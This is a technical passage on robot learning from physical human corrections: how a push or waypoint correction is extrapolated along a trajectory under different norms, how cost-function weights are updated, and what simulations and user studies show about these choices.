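Moving a single waypoint was more reasonable for these robots than the seven-waypoint example suggests. Their planner built trajectories by random sampling, and Zhang and Dragan point out that such trajectories have few, widely spaced waypoints. If a path has only a start, a middle and an end, only the middle can move, so every norm gives the same answer. If the robot then travels in straight lines between the waypoints, the correction tapers toward both ends, as it does under the velocity norm with seven waypoints. The spike appears when a trajectory optimiser produces many closely spaced waypoints and the robot still moves only one.

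The idea of choosing a norm came from work on adapting a demonstrated motion to a new start and goal. *Movement Primitives via Optimization* (Dragan, Muelling and colleagues, 2015) looked for the trajectory that met the new end points and was closest to the demonstration under a chosen norm. With the velocity norm, for example, moving the end of the seven-waypoint path by 3 while keeping the start fixed would give offsets of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3. The paper showed that dynamic movement primitives, a popular method for adapting demonstrations, already solved this problem in their usual form for one norm. Other norms allowed the robot to adapt some demonstrations more accurately, and the robot could learn from the user how a demonstration should change. Zhang and Dragan's problem is nearly the same, except that the ends stay fixed and a waypoint between them moves.

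### When the person pushes

So far, the robot has been given the exact position the person wanted for the waypoint. If the person pushes the arm while it is moving, the robot may measure a force instead. It then has to compute how far that force should bend the path and how the bend should spread along the path.

Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, used a push to reshape the robot's upcoming trajectory. Their robot used impedance control, which makes an arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. With impedance control alone, the arm gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the old path when they let go. Losey and O'Malley changed the path itself over a stretch lasting τ seconds, after which it rejoined the original.

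They also found the new path by minimising a cost with Lagrange multipliers, but their cost had two parts. One favoured moving the path in the direction of the push. The other penalised jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because people's reaching movements tend to have low jerk. The constraints fixed the first two and last two waypoints of the stretch. This keeps position and velocity continuous where the new path meets the old one, so the person feels no sudden change in force.

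The robot had to predict what the person would do next. Losey and O'Malley assumed that the push would continue unchanged for the whole stretch, partly because an earlier study had found that simple predictions of people's future inputs worked better than complex ones.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, took up this idea to learn a cost function. They treated the deformed path as the intended trajectory and calculated it with a simpler formula:

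ξ_I = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U.

The list U contains the person's force at the current time step and zeros at every other step. The positive number μ scales the deformation. Bajcsy and colleagues used a norm based on acceleration in their experiments, and Losey and colleagues later used the velocity norm in theirs.

The formula looks much like Zhang and Dragan's solution, and in the seven-waypoint example the two can give the same path. If we apply the velocity norm to the five inner waypoints, so that the ends cannot move, and set μ to 1, a push of 1 on the middle waypoint gives offsets of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0. A push of 2 doubles them to 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, which is the earlier result. The pull of 2 we found from the multiplier λ is therefore the push that would move the middle waypoint to 3.

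The assumption about future pushes also changes the shape. If a push of the same strength acts on all five inner waypoints, the velocity norm gives offsets in the ratio 2.5 : 4 : 4.5 : 4 : 2.5. When the middle offset is scaled to 3, the offsets for the whole trajectory are about 0, 1.67, 2.67, 3, 2.67, 1.67, 0, which is rounder than the straight taper.

With a fixed displacement, the corrected waypoint ends up at 3 wherever it is on the path and whatever the norm. With a push, its final position depends on several other things:

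- If μ is 2 instead of 1, a push of 2 moves the middle waypoint by 6.
- If the push of 2 acts on the third waypoint instead of the middle one, that waypoint moves by only 2.67, because it is closer to a fixed end.
- If the same path has 13 waypoints instead of seven, a push of 2 moves the middle one by 6, although neither the person nor the path has changed.

Losey and O'Malley removed the effect of the number of waypoints by rescaling the deformation. But a designer still has to choose μ, and can't do so from the person's force alone, because how hard someone pushes depends on their strength and how stiffly the arm resists, as well as how far they want the arm to move.

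A large μ lets light touches reshape the path, while a μ near zero makes the path hard to change. A longer τ also increases the total deformation, so the two settings must be adjusted together. Losey and O'Malley recommend starting with both near zero and raising them until the robot behaves as desired. In their experiment, they stopped when the interaction felt noticeably different from impedance control, with τ at 1.25 seconds. This is a reasonable way to make a robot pleasant to push, but it gives no particular reason to think the deformed path is the one the person had in mind.

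The experiment shows that people find such deformations useful. Ten people held the handle of a wrist exoskeleton and steered a cursor past two virtual obstacles. With deformation, they applied about half as much torque as with impedance control alone, and they actively pushed 21% of the time rather than 58%. Their movements were also smoother. Collisions and tracking errors were somewhat more common, but neither difference was statistically significant, though a study of only ten people could easily miss a real difference. The robot did not learn a cost function, so the study did not test whether the new paths matched what people intended.

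The robot may also mistake a collision or an accidental bump for a correction, so Losey and O'Malley filtered the force and ignored pushes below a threshold. They also suggest checking each deformed path against the arm's joint limits and known obstacles, and keeping the previous path if the new one fails. Zhang and Dragan's extrapolations could go through the same check.

The parameters that describe a trajectory, rather than a norm, can determine how a push spreads along it. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, described the desired trajectory with a set of parameters and let each push adjust them. A push changes a small part of the path if the parameters are individual waypoints, but the whole trajectory if they are broader properties, such as the position of the goal. This allows the end point to move, which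 the methods above rule out, but the designer has to know in advance which properties people will want to change. When the parameters were badly wrong, simpler methods that did no learning eventually performed better.

### Scoring the push without an intended trajectory

The robot could also avoid guessing the intended trajectory. In the noisy-choice formula, it would score the push by its long-run value, often called its Q-value. Written as a cost, Q_w(x, u) is the cost of taking action u in state x plus the lowest total cost that the robot could achieve afterwards, if the person's weights are w. The state x consists of the arm's joint positions and velocities. If the robot applies the action u_R and the person adds the push u_H, the probability of the push is

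P(u_H | x, u_R, w) ∝ exp(−Q_w(x, u_R + u_H)).

Bajcsy et al. and Losey et al. both start from this model, which assumes that the robot will behave perfectly after the push, as though it had just learned the true weights. The robot only needs to determine whether the push put the arm in a better position to finish the task, not what path the person imagined.

Suppose the arm is about to reach the laptop, and the person can either leave the arm alone or push it aside. The length weight is 1. As before, the numbers are invented.

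| Way to finish | Length | Laptop exposure | Cost, laptop weight 0 | Cost, laptop weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push, continue straight | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| No push, late detour | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Push, then continue around | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

If the laptop weight is 0, the best way to finish costs 3.0 without a push and 3.6 after one, so the model gives the push a probability of about 0.35. If the weight is 2, the costs are 5.5 without a push and 4.4 after one, and the probability is about 0.75. The push is therefore evidence for the higher weight, and the robot can infer this without a norm or a value for μ.

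To find the best way to finish its trajectory, the robot has to search separately for each weight in its cost function, because the answer can change. Without a push, for example, a robot with a laptop weight of 0 continues straight, while one with a weight of 2 makes a late detour. An extrapolation depends only on the robot's path and the person's correction, so the robot can calculate it once and compare its cost under any weights.

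Long-run values take a lot of computation because, to compare the push with its alternatives, the robot needs the best continuation after every push the person could have given, for every set of weights it considers. Three weights with ten possible values each make 1,000 combinations. With 100 possible pushes, a single correction would require 100,000 plans. Even at the 4.4 milliseconds per plan that Sundaralingam and colleagues report, computing them one after another would take over seven minutes, and the robot has to respond while the person is still holding the arm. A robot could compute many plans in parallel or share work between them. Zhang and Dragan suggest that approximations might eventually remove the need for an intended trajectory.

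Losey and colleagues tested how much the shortcut hurts performance in a simulation small enough to use the long-run values directly. A point robot carried a cup across a flat world, and the person's weight on height above the table had only two possible values. When the simulated person chose pushes according to the long-run model, the robot that used this model had a normalised regret of 0.55, and the robot that extrapolated a trajectory from each push had a regret of 0.62. The extrapolation may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the first robot also kept a probability for each possible weight, while the second kept only a single best estimate. The gap is small, but a poor guess about the other waypoints could matter more on a seven-joint arm, whose elbow and wrist complicate the rest of the path.

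## Updating the cost function from a correction

The robot now has two trajectories to compare: the one it planned, ξ_R, and its estimate of the one the person intended, ξ_I. It changes its weights according to the difference between their features:

w ← w − η(φ(ξ_I) − φ(ξ_R)).

If the intended trajectory has less of a feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature goes up, so the robot penalizes it more. If it has more, the weight goes down. The learning rate η, a positive number, scales the change. Zhang and Dragan write it as β, but this report already uses β for how reliably a person chooses. For example, if closeness to the laptop falls from 3 to 1 and η is 0.1, the laptop weight rises by 0.2. The robot then plans a new trajectory with the new weights.

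### From noisy choices to the update rule

Bajcsy and colleagues derived this rule for people who push a moving arm, and Losey and colleagues later explained the derivation in more detail. Both groups begin with an ideal robot, which would keep a probability for every possible set of weights and choose its actions partly to learn more about the weights. This behaviour takes far too long to compute during a push, so both groups make a series of approximations.

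They start by assuming that the robot will know the true weights one time step from now. This is called the QMDP approximation, and it separates learning from planning. The robot has no reason to do something odd just to see whether the person objects, and it never plans on the person's help. They also replace the full set of probabilities with the single most probable weight vector, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Finally, they work with whole trajectories instead of single actions, which is why the robot needs an intended trajectory at all. The noisy-choice formula, with β set to 1, then becomes

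P(ξ_I | w) = exp(−w·φ(ξ_I) − ρ‖ξ_I − ξ_R‖²) / ∫ exp(−w·φ(ξ) − ρ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ.

The term with ρ is new. It stands for the person's effort, since a bigger change to the trajectory takes more pushing.

To approximate the denominator, Losey and colleagues use Laplace's method, which treats the quantity inside the exponential as a parabola around one point, here the robot's own trajectory. The integral then has a simple solution, and apart from a constant the formula reduces to

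P(ξ_I | w) ≈ exp(−w·φ(ξ_I) + w·φ(ξ_R) − ρ‖ξ_I − ξ_R‖²).

This step is probably the riskiest, because the simplified formula does not account for the fact that the robot's trajectory is the best one only under its current weights, or that the width of the parabola also depends on the weights. The error is small if ρ is large, because then only trajectories close to the robot's own contribute much to the integral.

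Two assumptions remain. One is that corrections are independent of each other once we know the weights, so that their probabilities multiply. The robot updates its weights at every time step during a push, so it treats one long push as many separate pieces of evidence. The other is a Gaussian prior, centred on the initial weights w₀ and with variance η:

P(w) ∝ exp(−‖w − w₀‖² / 2η).

After one correction, the most probable weights are the ones that minimise

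w·(φ(ξ_I) − φ(ξ_R)) + ‖w − w₀‖² / 2η.

The effort term has dropped out because it does not depend on w. What is left is a compromise between making the intended trajectory cheaper than the robot's and staying close to the old weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

φ(ξ_I) − φ(ξ_R) + (w − w₀)/η = 0,

which rearranges to the update rule. Every further correction adds its own difference in features, so the robot can simply start each update from its latest weights.

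The learning rate is therefore the variance of the prior. If we had kept β in the formula, the learning rate would be β times the variance. A designer who raises η assumes either that people are more reliable or that the initial weights are less reliable, and the update rule is the same in both cases.

In the formula for a comparison, the probability of the person's choice levels off at 1, so a robot that already agrees with the person learns little from the same choice again. Laplace's method has the side effect of removing this leveling off, because the logarithm of the probability in the simplified formula is linear in the weights. As long as its plan stays the same, the robot changes its weights as much after the tenth identical correction as after the first.

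It never becomes more certain of them, either, because multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its centre without narrowing it. Other methods try to fix this. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) describes one by Losey and O'Malley that tracks the uncertainty with a Kalman filter, a standard way of combining noisy measurements. Ngui and colleagues mention another, StROL, which modifies the learning rule so that noisy corrections disturb it less.

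### One correction, three sets of weights

We can now return to the straight path with seven waypoints, numbered 0 to 6, where the person moves the middle one from an offset of 0 to 3. The cost has three features:

- the sum of the squared differences between consecutive offsets, which measures squared velocity
- the number of waypoints from 2 to 4 with an offset below 1.5, which are near the laptop
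- the number of waypoints out of 1 and 5 with an offset of 1 or more, which are near a mug

The robot starts with the weights (1, 0, 0), so it cares only about smoothness, and its learning rate is 0.1.

| Trajectory | Squared velocity | Near laptop | Near mug | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's path | 0 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Euclidean | 18 | 2 | 0 | (−0.8, 0.1, 0) |
| Velocity | 6 | 0 | 2 | (0.4, 0.3, −0.2) |
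| Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | (0.28, 0.3, 0) |

For example, under the Euclidean norm, squared velocity rises by 18 and the laptop count falls by 1. The new weights are 1 − 0.1 × 18 = −0.8 for smoothness and 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the laptop.

All three robots have learned that the person wants to avoid the laptop, but two of them have also learned something false. The Euclidean robot now has a negative weight on squared velocity, so jerky motion lowers its cost. Its best plan is to swing from side to side as far as its joints allow. The velocity robot has a negative weight on the mug because the gradual detour happened to pass it, although the person only wanted to move the cup away from the laptop. The lowest-cost path under its new weights has offsets of 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0, which clears the laptop but also detours to pass near the mug.

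The kernel robot chooses the offsets 0, 0.75, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.75, 0. This is the smallest detour that clears the laptop, and it also misses the mug, though partly by luck. If the mug had been close enough to count at an offset of 0.3, the kernel robot would have learned a lower cost for being near it too.

The smoothness weight fell in all three cases. The robot began with the smoothest possible path, so any correction would have added squared velocity and lowered the weight.

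### Keeping the smoothness weight fixed

Losey and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulations by fixing the weight on velocity and learning only the others. Only the ratios between weights affect the motion, so fixing one loses nothing as long as the person wants at least some smoothness. Zhang and Dragan's robot starts with all its weights at zero and still plans a straight line at first, presumably because its trajectory optimiser adds its own velocity cost, which would have a similar effect to fixing the weight.

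With the smoothness weight fixed at 1, the Euclidean, velocity and kernel robots end up with weights (1, 0.1, 0), (1, 0.3, −0.2) and (1, 0.3, 0). The Euclidean robot's cost function no longer favors jerky motion, but it learns slowly. The smallest detour around the laptop has a squared velocity of 2.25 and removes three waypoints from the laptop's surroundings, so it is worth taking only if the laptop weight is above 0.75. The Euclidean robot would need the same correction eight times to reach that weight, and the kernel robot three times. The velocity robot takes a detour after only two corrections, but partly because its cost function still favors being near the mug.

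In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) suggest more general remedies. Their route planner needed every step to have a positive cost, because otherwise a robot could keep lowering its total cost by travelling further. One remedy is to set any negative weight to zero after each update. In our example, this would remove the preference for being near the mug, but it would leave the Euclidean robot with a smoothness weight of 0 and no reason to prefer a smooth detour to a jerky one. The designer also has to know in advance that no one could want more of a feature. Zhang and Dragan's simulated scenes included boxes that the arm was supposed to stay close to, which it could not have learned to do if negative weights on closeness were forbidden. Ratliff and colleagues also suggest centring the prior on the designer's best guess, or adding constraints such as requiring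 one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another.

The update also depends on the features' units. Suppose the robot divided squared velocity by 18, so that the Euclidean correction raised it by 1 instead of 18. To represent the same preferences, the smoothness weight would have to start at 18, and the correction would lower it to 17.9. In the old units, the weight would fall from 1 to only 0.994, instead of to −0.8. The Gaussian prior has the same width for every weight, so changing the units changes what the robot assumes about each feature. Losey and colleagues scale their features to make them equally sensitive, which is reasonable, but a designer still has to decide what range of values to expect.

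Lowering the learning rate is less useful. With η = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the Euclidean robot's smoothness weight still becomes negative at the sixth identical correction, before the robot has gone around the laptop even once.

### The same rule in search engines and route planning

Before the rule was used with pushes, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) developed it in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* for systems such as search engines. The system presents a ranking, and the user responds with a slightly better one, for instance by clicking on the third result and ignoring the first two. The user never has to provide the best possible ranking. Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, adds the features of the improved ranking to the weights and subtracts those of the original. This is the same update with a learning rate of 1, except that the signs are reversed because the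 algorithm maximises a utility instead of minimising a cost.

Jain and colleagues applied the algorithm to robot arms by treating the corrected trajectory as the user's improved answer. Their method is the Euclidean case in the table above.

Maximum margin planning learns from demonstrations with nearly the same update rule. Ratliff and colleagues look for weights that give an expert's route a lower cost than every other route, by a margin that grows as the other route differs more from the expert's. At each step, their algorithm finds the route with the lowest cost after subtracting the margin, and shifts the weights according to the difference between that route's features and the expert's. It also shrinks all the weights slightly. Removing the margin and the shrinking, and replacing the expert's route with the intended trajectory, gives the update rule for corrections. Ratliff and colleagues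 had already noted that a robot could learn one task at a time by observing corrections to the path it suggested.

The preference perceptron assumes only that each correction is better than the plan it replaced. Jain and colleagues compared it with a version of maximum margin planning that treated every correction as an optimal demonstration and retrained on all of them after each new one. They tested both methods on household and grocery checkout tasks, using 3,400 trajectories that experts had scored from 1 to 5. Maximum margin planning ranked the trajectories much less well, even though Jain and colleagues chose one of its settings with hindsight to help it. They attribute its poorer ranking to contradictions that build up in the training data, since a trajectory that the person offers as a small improvement may be worse than one they offer later.

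### How quickly the regret falls

Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that the preference perceptron's average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many corrections.

Let w* be the person's true weights, and let R be the greatest length that any trajectory's list of features can have. The robot starts with all weights at zero and uses η = 1. Write Δ for φ(ξ_I) − φ(ξ_R). After an update, the squared length of the weight vector is

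‖w − Δ‖² = ‖w‖² − 2w·Δ + ‖Δ‖².

The robot's trajectory had the lowest cost under w, so w·Δ cannot be negative. Since Δ is also at most 2R long, each correction adds at most 4R² to the squared length of w, and after N corrections w is at most 2R√N long.

If a correction lowers the true cost by g, then −w*·Δ = g, and the update increases w*·w by g. After N corrections, the total improvement therefore equals w*·w, which is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, and so at most 2R√N‖w*‖. Because the total grows no faster than √N, the average improvement per correction must shrink toward zero as N grows.

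To turn this into a statement about regret, we need to know how the improvements compare with the best possible ones. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that each correction removes at least a fraction α of the robot's regret, and call such feedback α-informative. The average regret is then at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√N).

The robot does not need to know α. If the condition holds only on average over the corrections a person might give, the bound still applies to the expected regret. If corrections fall short of the condition, the bound increases by the average shortfall divided by α, and this added term does not shrink as N grows.

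Zhang and Dragan state the condition for their own method more loosely, requiring that corrections produce trajectories with lower cost in expectation. This is not strictly enough, because each correction could lower the cost but remove an ever smaller share of the remaining regret, so that no fixed α would cover them all. The proof also assumes that the robot has found the lowest-cost trajectory under its own weights, which a trajectory optimiser does not guarantee.

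Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can improve on 1/√N in every case. However, their worst case uses a new feature in every round, so nothing the system learns helps it later. A robot with three recurring features could do considerably better.

The condition applies to the extrapolated trajectory, which is partly the robot's own guess. Suppose the person's true weights in the seven-waypoint example are (0.2, 2, 1), so they mainly want to avoid the laptop but also dislike being near the mug. The best path is then the small detour the kernel robot chose, which has a true cost of 0.45.

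| Trajectory | True cost | Share of the regret removed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's path | 6 | – |
| Euclidean | 7.6 | −29% |
| Velocity | 3.2 | 50% |
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 1.44 | 82% |

The person put the waypoint well clear of the laptop, but the Euclidean reading of the correction is worse than the path it was meant to improve. Removing one waypoint from the laptop's surroundings lowers the cost by 2, but the added 18 units of squared velocity raise it by 3.6. If every correction were like this, the extra term in the bound would be at least 7.15. The robot's regret before it learned anything was only 5.55, so the guarantee would be worthless. If the person had moved the waypoint only to 1.5, just far enough to clear the laptop, the Euclidean reading would have been fine, with a total cost of 4.9.

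The velocity reading meets the condition with α = 0.5, although it taught the robot to move close to the mug. The guarantee allows for such mistakes because the person can correct the next path, which passes too close to the mug, and so raise the mug's weight in the cost function again. But this correction is more work for the person.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested, for web search, whether people's feedback is usually an improvement, using records of 16 students who had answered questions with Google. Putting the clicked results first improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%. An equivalent test for a robot would have to include the extrapolation as well as the person's own choice.

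### Learning compared with bending the path

A robot could also follow the intended trajectory without updating the weights. Losey and colleagues used a simulation to compare this approach with learning the weights. A point robot carried coffee across a flat world, and a simulated person, who did not want it to pass over a laptop, guided it back whenever it strayed too far from the desired path. One version of the robot took the deformed path as its new plan. The other used the same deformed path to update the weight on the laptop, then planned a new path.

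The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The robot that only deformed its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push changed only part of the path and the changes had to add up. However, the simulation favored the learning robot, since its features could express exactly what the person wanted. If the features had not included the laptop, the learning robot could have learned nothing useful from the pushes, while the other robot would have worked as before.

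The main test with people, first reported by Bajcsy and colleagues, compared learning from pushes to impedance control alone, which returns the arm to its old path after a push. Ten people with technical backgrounds tried each of three tasks twice with each method, using a JACO2 arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. The participants saw the desired motion beforehand and had to make the robot follow it with as little pushing as possible.

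With learning, people used significantly less force and spent significantly less time pushing, and the robot's motion had a significantly lower cost. The participants noticed the difference, as shown by their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better in every row.

| Question | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot understand what I wanted? | 1.70 | 5.10 |
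| Did it need little correction? | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Did it work with me? | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Could I anticipate its response? | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the one for a related question about whether the robot's response was surprising. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode" and then did the task correctly. An arm that always returns to its old path is easy to predict, even if that path is wrong. Losey and colleagues tried to let people feel what the robot was planning. After each update, the robot replans the whole trajectory from its original start, not from the arm's current position. If it planned from the current position, the arm would never resist, and the person could not tell whether the new plan was any better.

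These results show that learning from a push beats ignoring it, but they are weaker evidence that this update rule is a good way to learn. In each task the robot had only two features, velocity and the one whose weight was wrong, so there was no third feature, such as one involving a mug, that it could have adjusted by mistake. The study's cost measure also covered only the feature with the wrong weight, so a robot that kept away from the laptop by moving more jerkily would have scored just as well. Nobody in the study worked with an arm that kept the deformed path without updating its weights, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from learning weights and how much from not going back to the old plan.

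### Corrections that improve a policy instead

Much recent work uses corrections without learning a cost function. The robot instead has a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns what it senses directly into its next action. It learns the policy from demonstrations and then uses people's corrections to improve it. In the simplest version, the robot treats each correction as an example of the right action and learns to copy it.

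Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) found in *When, Where, and What to Correct* that copying corrections may be a poor way to use them. They worked with a humanoid robot that had learned three tasks from about 55 demonstrations each: stacking trays, putting a marker into a narrow groove and stacking cups. It usually got to the right place but then failed because of small errors. For each task, a person supervised eight to ten runs and used a handheld controller to add small adjustments to the robot's actions.

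The method, adaptive residual correction, leaves the original policy unchanged and learns a small adjustment to add to it. The robot uses the corrections to learn when an adjustment is likely to be needed and which combinations of joint movements people use to make one. Although the arm has seven joints, two or three such combinations accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections. The robot then practises on its own within these limits, using reinforcement learning to find out which adjustments lead to success. The table shows the number of successes in 12 trials.

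| Task | Original policy | Copying the corrections | Adaptive residual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Insert marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stack cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The new method raised the average success rate from 33% to 75%, while copying left it at 31%. With 12 trials per cell, the results for single tasks are rough, and the comparison is not entirely fair because the copying robot could adjust all seven joints freely. Singh and colleagues also trained a copying version with the same limits as their own method. Its median adjustment was 0.52 degrees, compared with 0.14 for their method, but they do not report how often it succeeded.

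Singh and colleagues take only the time and the direction from the person and find the rest by trial and error, so they don't need to extrapolate. Their method also doesn't require a list of features or a norm.

But trial and error requires a way to tell success from failure. Success is clear when the robot is stacking trays, so it can practise until they are stacked. When an arm carries a cup past a laptop, the cup arrives whichever path the arm takes, and only the preference the robot is trying to learn distinguishes a good path from a bad one. Unlike a cost function, a refined policy is also tied to the task the robot practised. It may also depend on who corrected the robot, since people differ in when they step in.

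## How far a correction should spread along the trajectory

In the laptop and mug example, the kernel robot did best, but partly by luck. Zhang and Dragan compared norms across many random scenes and then with people, which gives a better idea of when a wide spread helps.

### Random scenes in simulation

Each simulated scene contained objects of several types. Each type had its own feature, and random weights determined whether the arm should avoid objects of that type or stay close to them. The number of types and the number of objects of each type varied, with 25 scenes for every combination.

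The simulated person knew the optimal trajectory. In each round, they found the time step where the robot's planned configuration was furthest from the optimal one and moved that waypoint exactly onto the optimal trajectory. The robot then extrapolated the correction, updated its weights and planned again. To make the scenes comparable, Zhang and Dragan scaled the costs so that the optimal trajectory had a cost of 0 and the robot's initial straight line had a cost of 1. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each norm, since wide kernels change the weights more with each correction and worked best with lower rates. Without this tuning, differences in step size could have determined which norm performed best.

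Wide kernels led to lower median costs in scenes with few types and few objects. Their advantage was smaller when there were many types, and narrow kernels became more effective as scenes became more cluttered. The velocity norm did somewhat better than the Euclidean norm, except in scenes with both heavy clutter and many types.

### Why clutter favours a narrow spread

A wide spread works in a simple scene because the optimal trajectory is smooth. If the arm has to avoid a single box, the best path starts to bend well before the box and straightens out well after it. The corrected waypoint is only one point on this bend. A wide norm fills in much of the rest, so the robot learns from all the waypoints that should have moved.

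The simulation may also favour the velocity norm slightly. The robot starts with a straight line, and the velocity norm picks the path through the corrected waypoint with the lowest squared velocity. TrajOpt, which computed the simulated person's optimal trajectory, also penalises squared velocity, so the robot's first guess and the trajectory it is trying to find come from similar criteria.

But every extra waypoint that the robot moves could pass close to something else, as the velocity robot's detour did with the mug. The kernel robot would have made the same mistake with σ = 2 instead of σ = 1. More objects make such accidents more likely. In the seven-waypoint example, the velocity norm moves four waypoints that the person did not touch. Suppose each of these has a 10% chance of passing close enough to each other object to change a feature, independently across waypoints and objects.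 The chance of at least one accidental change is then 34% with one other object and 88% with five.

Several objects of the same type can cause a different problem, because one feature adds up the closeness to all of them. Suppose one or two more laptops are where the mug was. The table shows how much the same correction changes the laptop weight, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Objects in the mug's place | Euclidean | Velocity | Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 |
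|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| One more laptop | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Two more laptops | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

With two more laptops, the velocity robot's detour is closer to laptops overall than the original path was. The robot therefore lowers the laptop weight, even though the person was moving the cup away from a laptop. A lower learning rate would make this error smaller but not change its direction.

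### Teaching a real arm

Zhang and Dragan's user study compared only the Euclidean and velocity norms. The 26 students had to teach the arm the three preferences about the table and the laptop. They said which waypoint they wanted, then moved the arm by hand while its motors cancelled its weight.

Each student used both norms, in an order that varied between students, and gave up to five corrections with each. They could stop early if the robot's plan looked exactly like the optimal trajectory, which they had already seen. Each student worked in one of two scenes and was told to correct either any waypoint they liked or the one where the plan differed most from the optimal trajectory.

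Plans had a significantly lower true cost with the velocity norm (p < 0.0001). The size of this advantage depended on the scene, and it was significant in scene 2 but only marginally significant in scene 1. The students also thought the velocity norm's extrapolated trajectories were closer to what they had in mind (p < 0.0001), and they rated its new plans higher (p = 0.003).

After finishing with each norm, they rated six statements about the robot. The table shows the p-value for the difference between the norms.

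| Statement | p-value |
|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted by the end | 0.017 |
| Its performance improved over time | 0.091 |
| I had to keep correcting it | 0.003 |
| I could easily anticipate its response | < 0.0001 |
| Physically interacting with it was easy | 0.776 |
| I knew how to get it to do the task correctly | 0.0006 |

The significant differences all favoured the velocity norm. The choice of norm made no clear difference to how easy the arm was to handle, which makes sense because the students moved it in the same way in both conditions.

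Students who chose freely where to correct ended up with lower costs than students told to correct the largest difference (p = 0.041), but they gave the extrapolated trajectories lower ratings (p = 0.049). Zhang and Dragan conclude from the costs that people have good intuitions about where to intervene. The ratings may be compatible with this. Correcting the largest difference removes the most obvious error, so the extrapolated trajectory may look better, but that difference could be in an elbow angle that hardly affects any feature, and correcting it would teach the robot little. Both effects are barely significant and compare different groups of students, so they could also be due to chance. If the cost effect is real, the simulated person, who always corrected the largest difference, used a worse strategy than people choose for themselves.

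### What the study can tell us about clutter

Zhang and Dragan designed one scene to benefit from a wide spread. In the other, they expected local corrections might work better because the features could conflict. For example, a wide detour around the laptop might take the cup off the table. They do not say which scene was which. If scene 1 was the one for local corrections, the velocity norm's smaller advantage there fits the simulation. If it was scene 2, the velocity norm did best in the scene where it should have done worse. This second possibility is plausible because the students found scene 2 harder, as one might expect if its features conflicted.

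The Euclidean norm did not perform best in either scene. Both scenes had only three features and one laptop, so they were simple by the simulation's standards. The simulation predicts that a wide spread does well in simple scenes. The evidence that clutter favours a narrow spread therefore comes from simulated people.

The students were also copying a trajectory from an optimiser, so the one they had in mind was probably smooth, which favours the velocity norm over one that produces a spike. Zhang and Dragan acknowledge that they gave up real preferences to get an objective measure of cost. Someone with their own preferences might care only about the few centimetres of the path next to the laptop.

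The learning rate could also explain part of the difference in cost. Zhang and Dragan report tuning it for each norm in the simulation, but not in the user study. If both norms used the same rate, the velocity robot probably took larger steps, which could lower the cost faster when people can give only five corrections. The p-value for cost is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test treated roughly 300 plans from 26 people as separate observations. The ratings of the extrapolated trajectories are stronger evidence, because the test used each person's average rating and the learning rate does not affect how a correction spreads.

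The study gives good reason not to move only one waypoint on a trajectory that has many. However, it does not show that the change should taper over the whole motion, because it did not test a kernel that spread the change over only part of the path, such as a third.

### Learning the norm, or asking for it

Zhang and Dragan say the biggest limitation of their method is that the norm must be chosen in advance, and suggest that robots should learn the norm from the user. Several later papers still used a fixed rule. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses a norm based on acceleration and mentions that other norms are possible. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) and *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023)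 also spread each correction along the robot's path before learning from it.

One way to learn a norm is from demonstrations. A robot with several of them can estimate the covariance matrix A⁻¹ instead of assuming it. If all the demonstrations share the same start and end, a correction of Δq at time t moves waypoint i by

Δq × Cov(i, t) / Var(t).

For example, if the covariance between two waypoints is 0.8 times the variance of the corrected one, a correction of 3 moves the other waypoint by 2.4. *Non Parametric Imitation Learning of Robot Motor Skills* explains that probabilistic movement primitives, a method for learning motions from demonstrations, already adapt to new waypoints with this kind of calculation. But the calculation requires the demonstrations that corrections were supposed to replace. The covariance also describes how demonstrations differ from each other, and people may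 want a correction to spread differently.

The right spread may also vary from person to person. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) cites work by Schrum and colleagues that learns how each person's style of correcting maps to what they intend. A similar method could learn that one person's small adjustments apply to the whole motion, while another's apply only near the point of correction.

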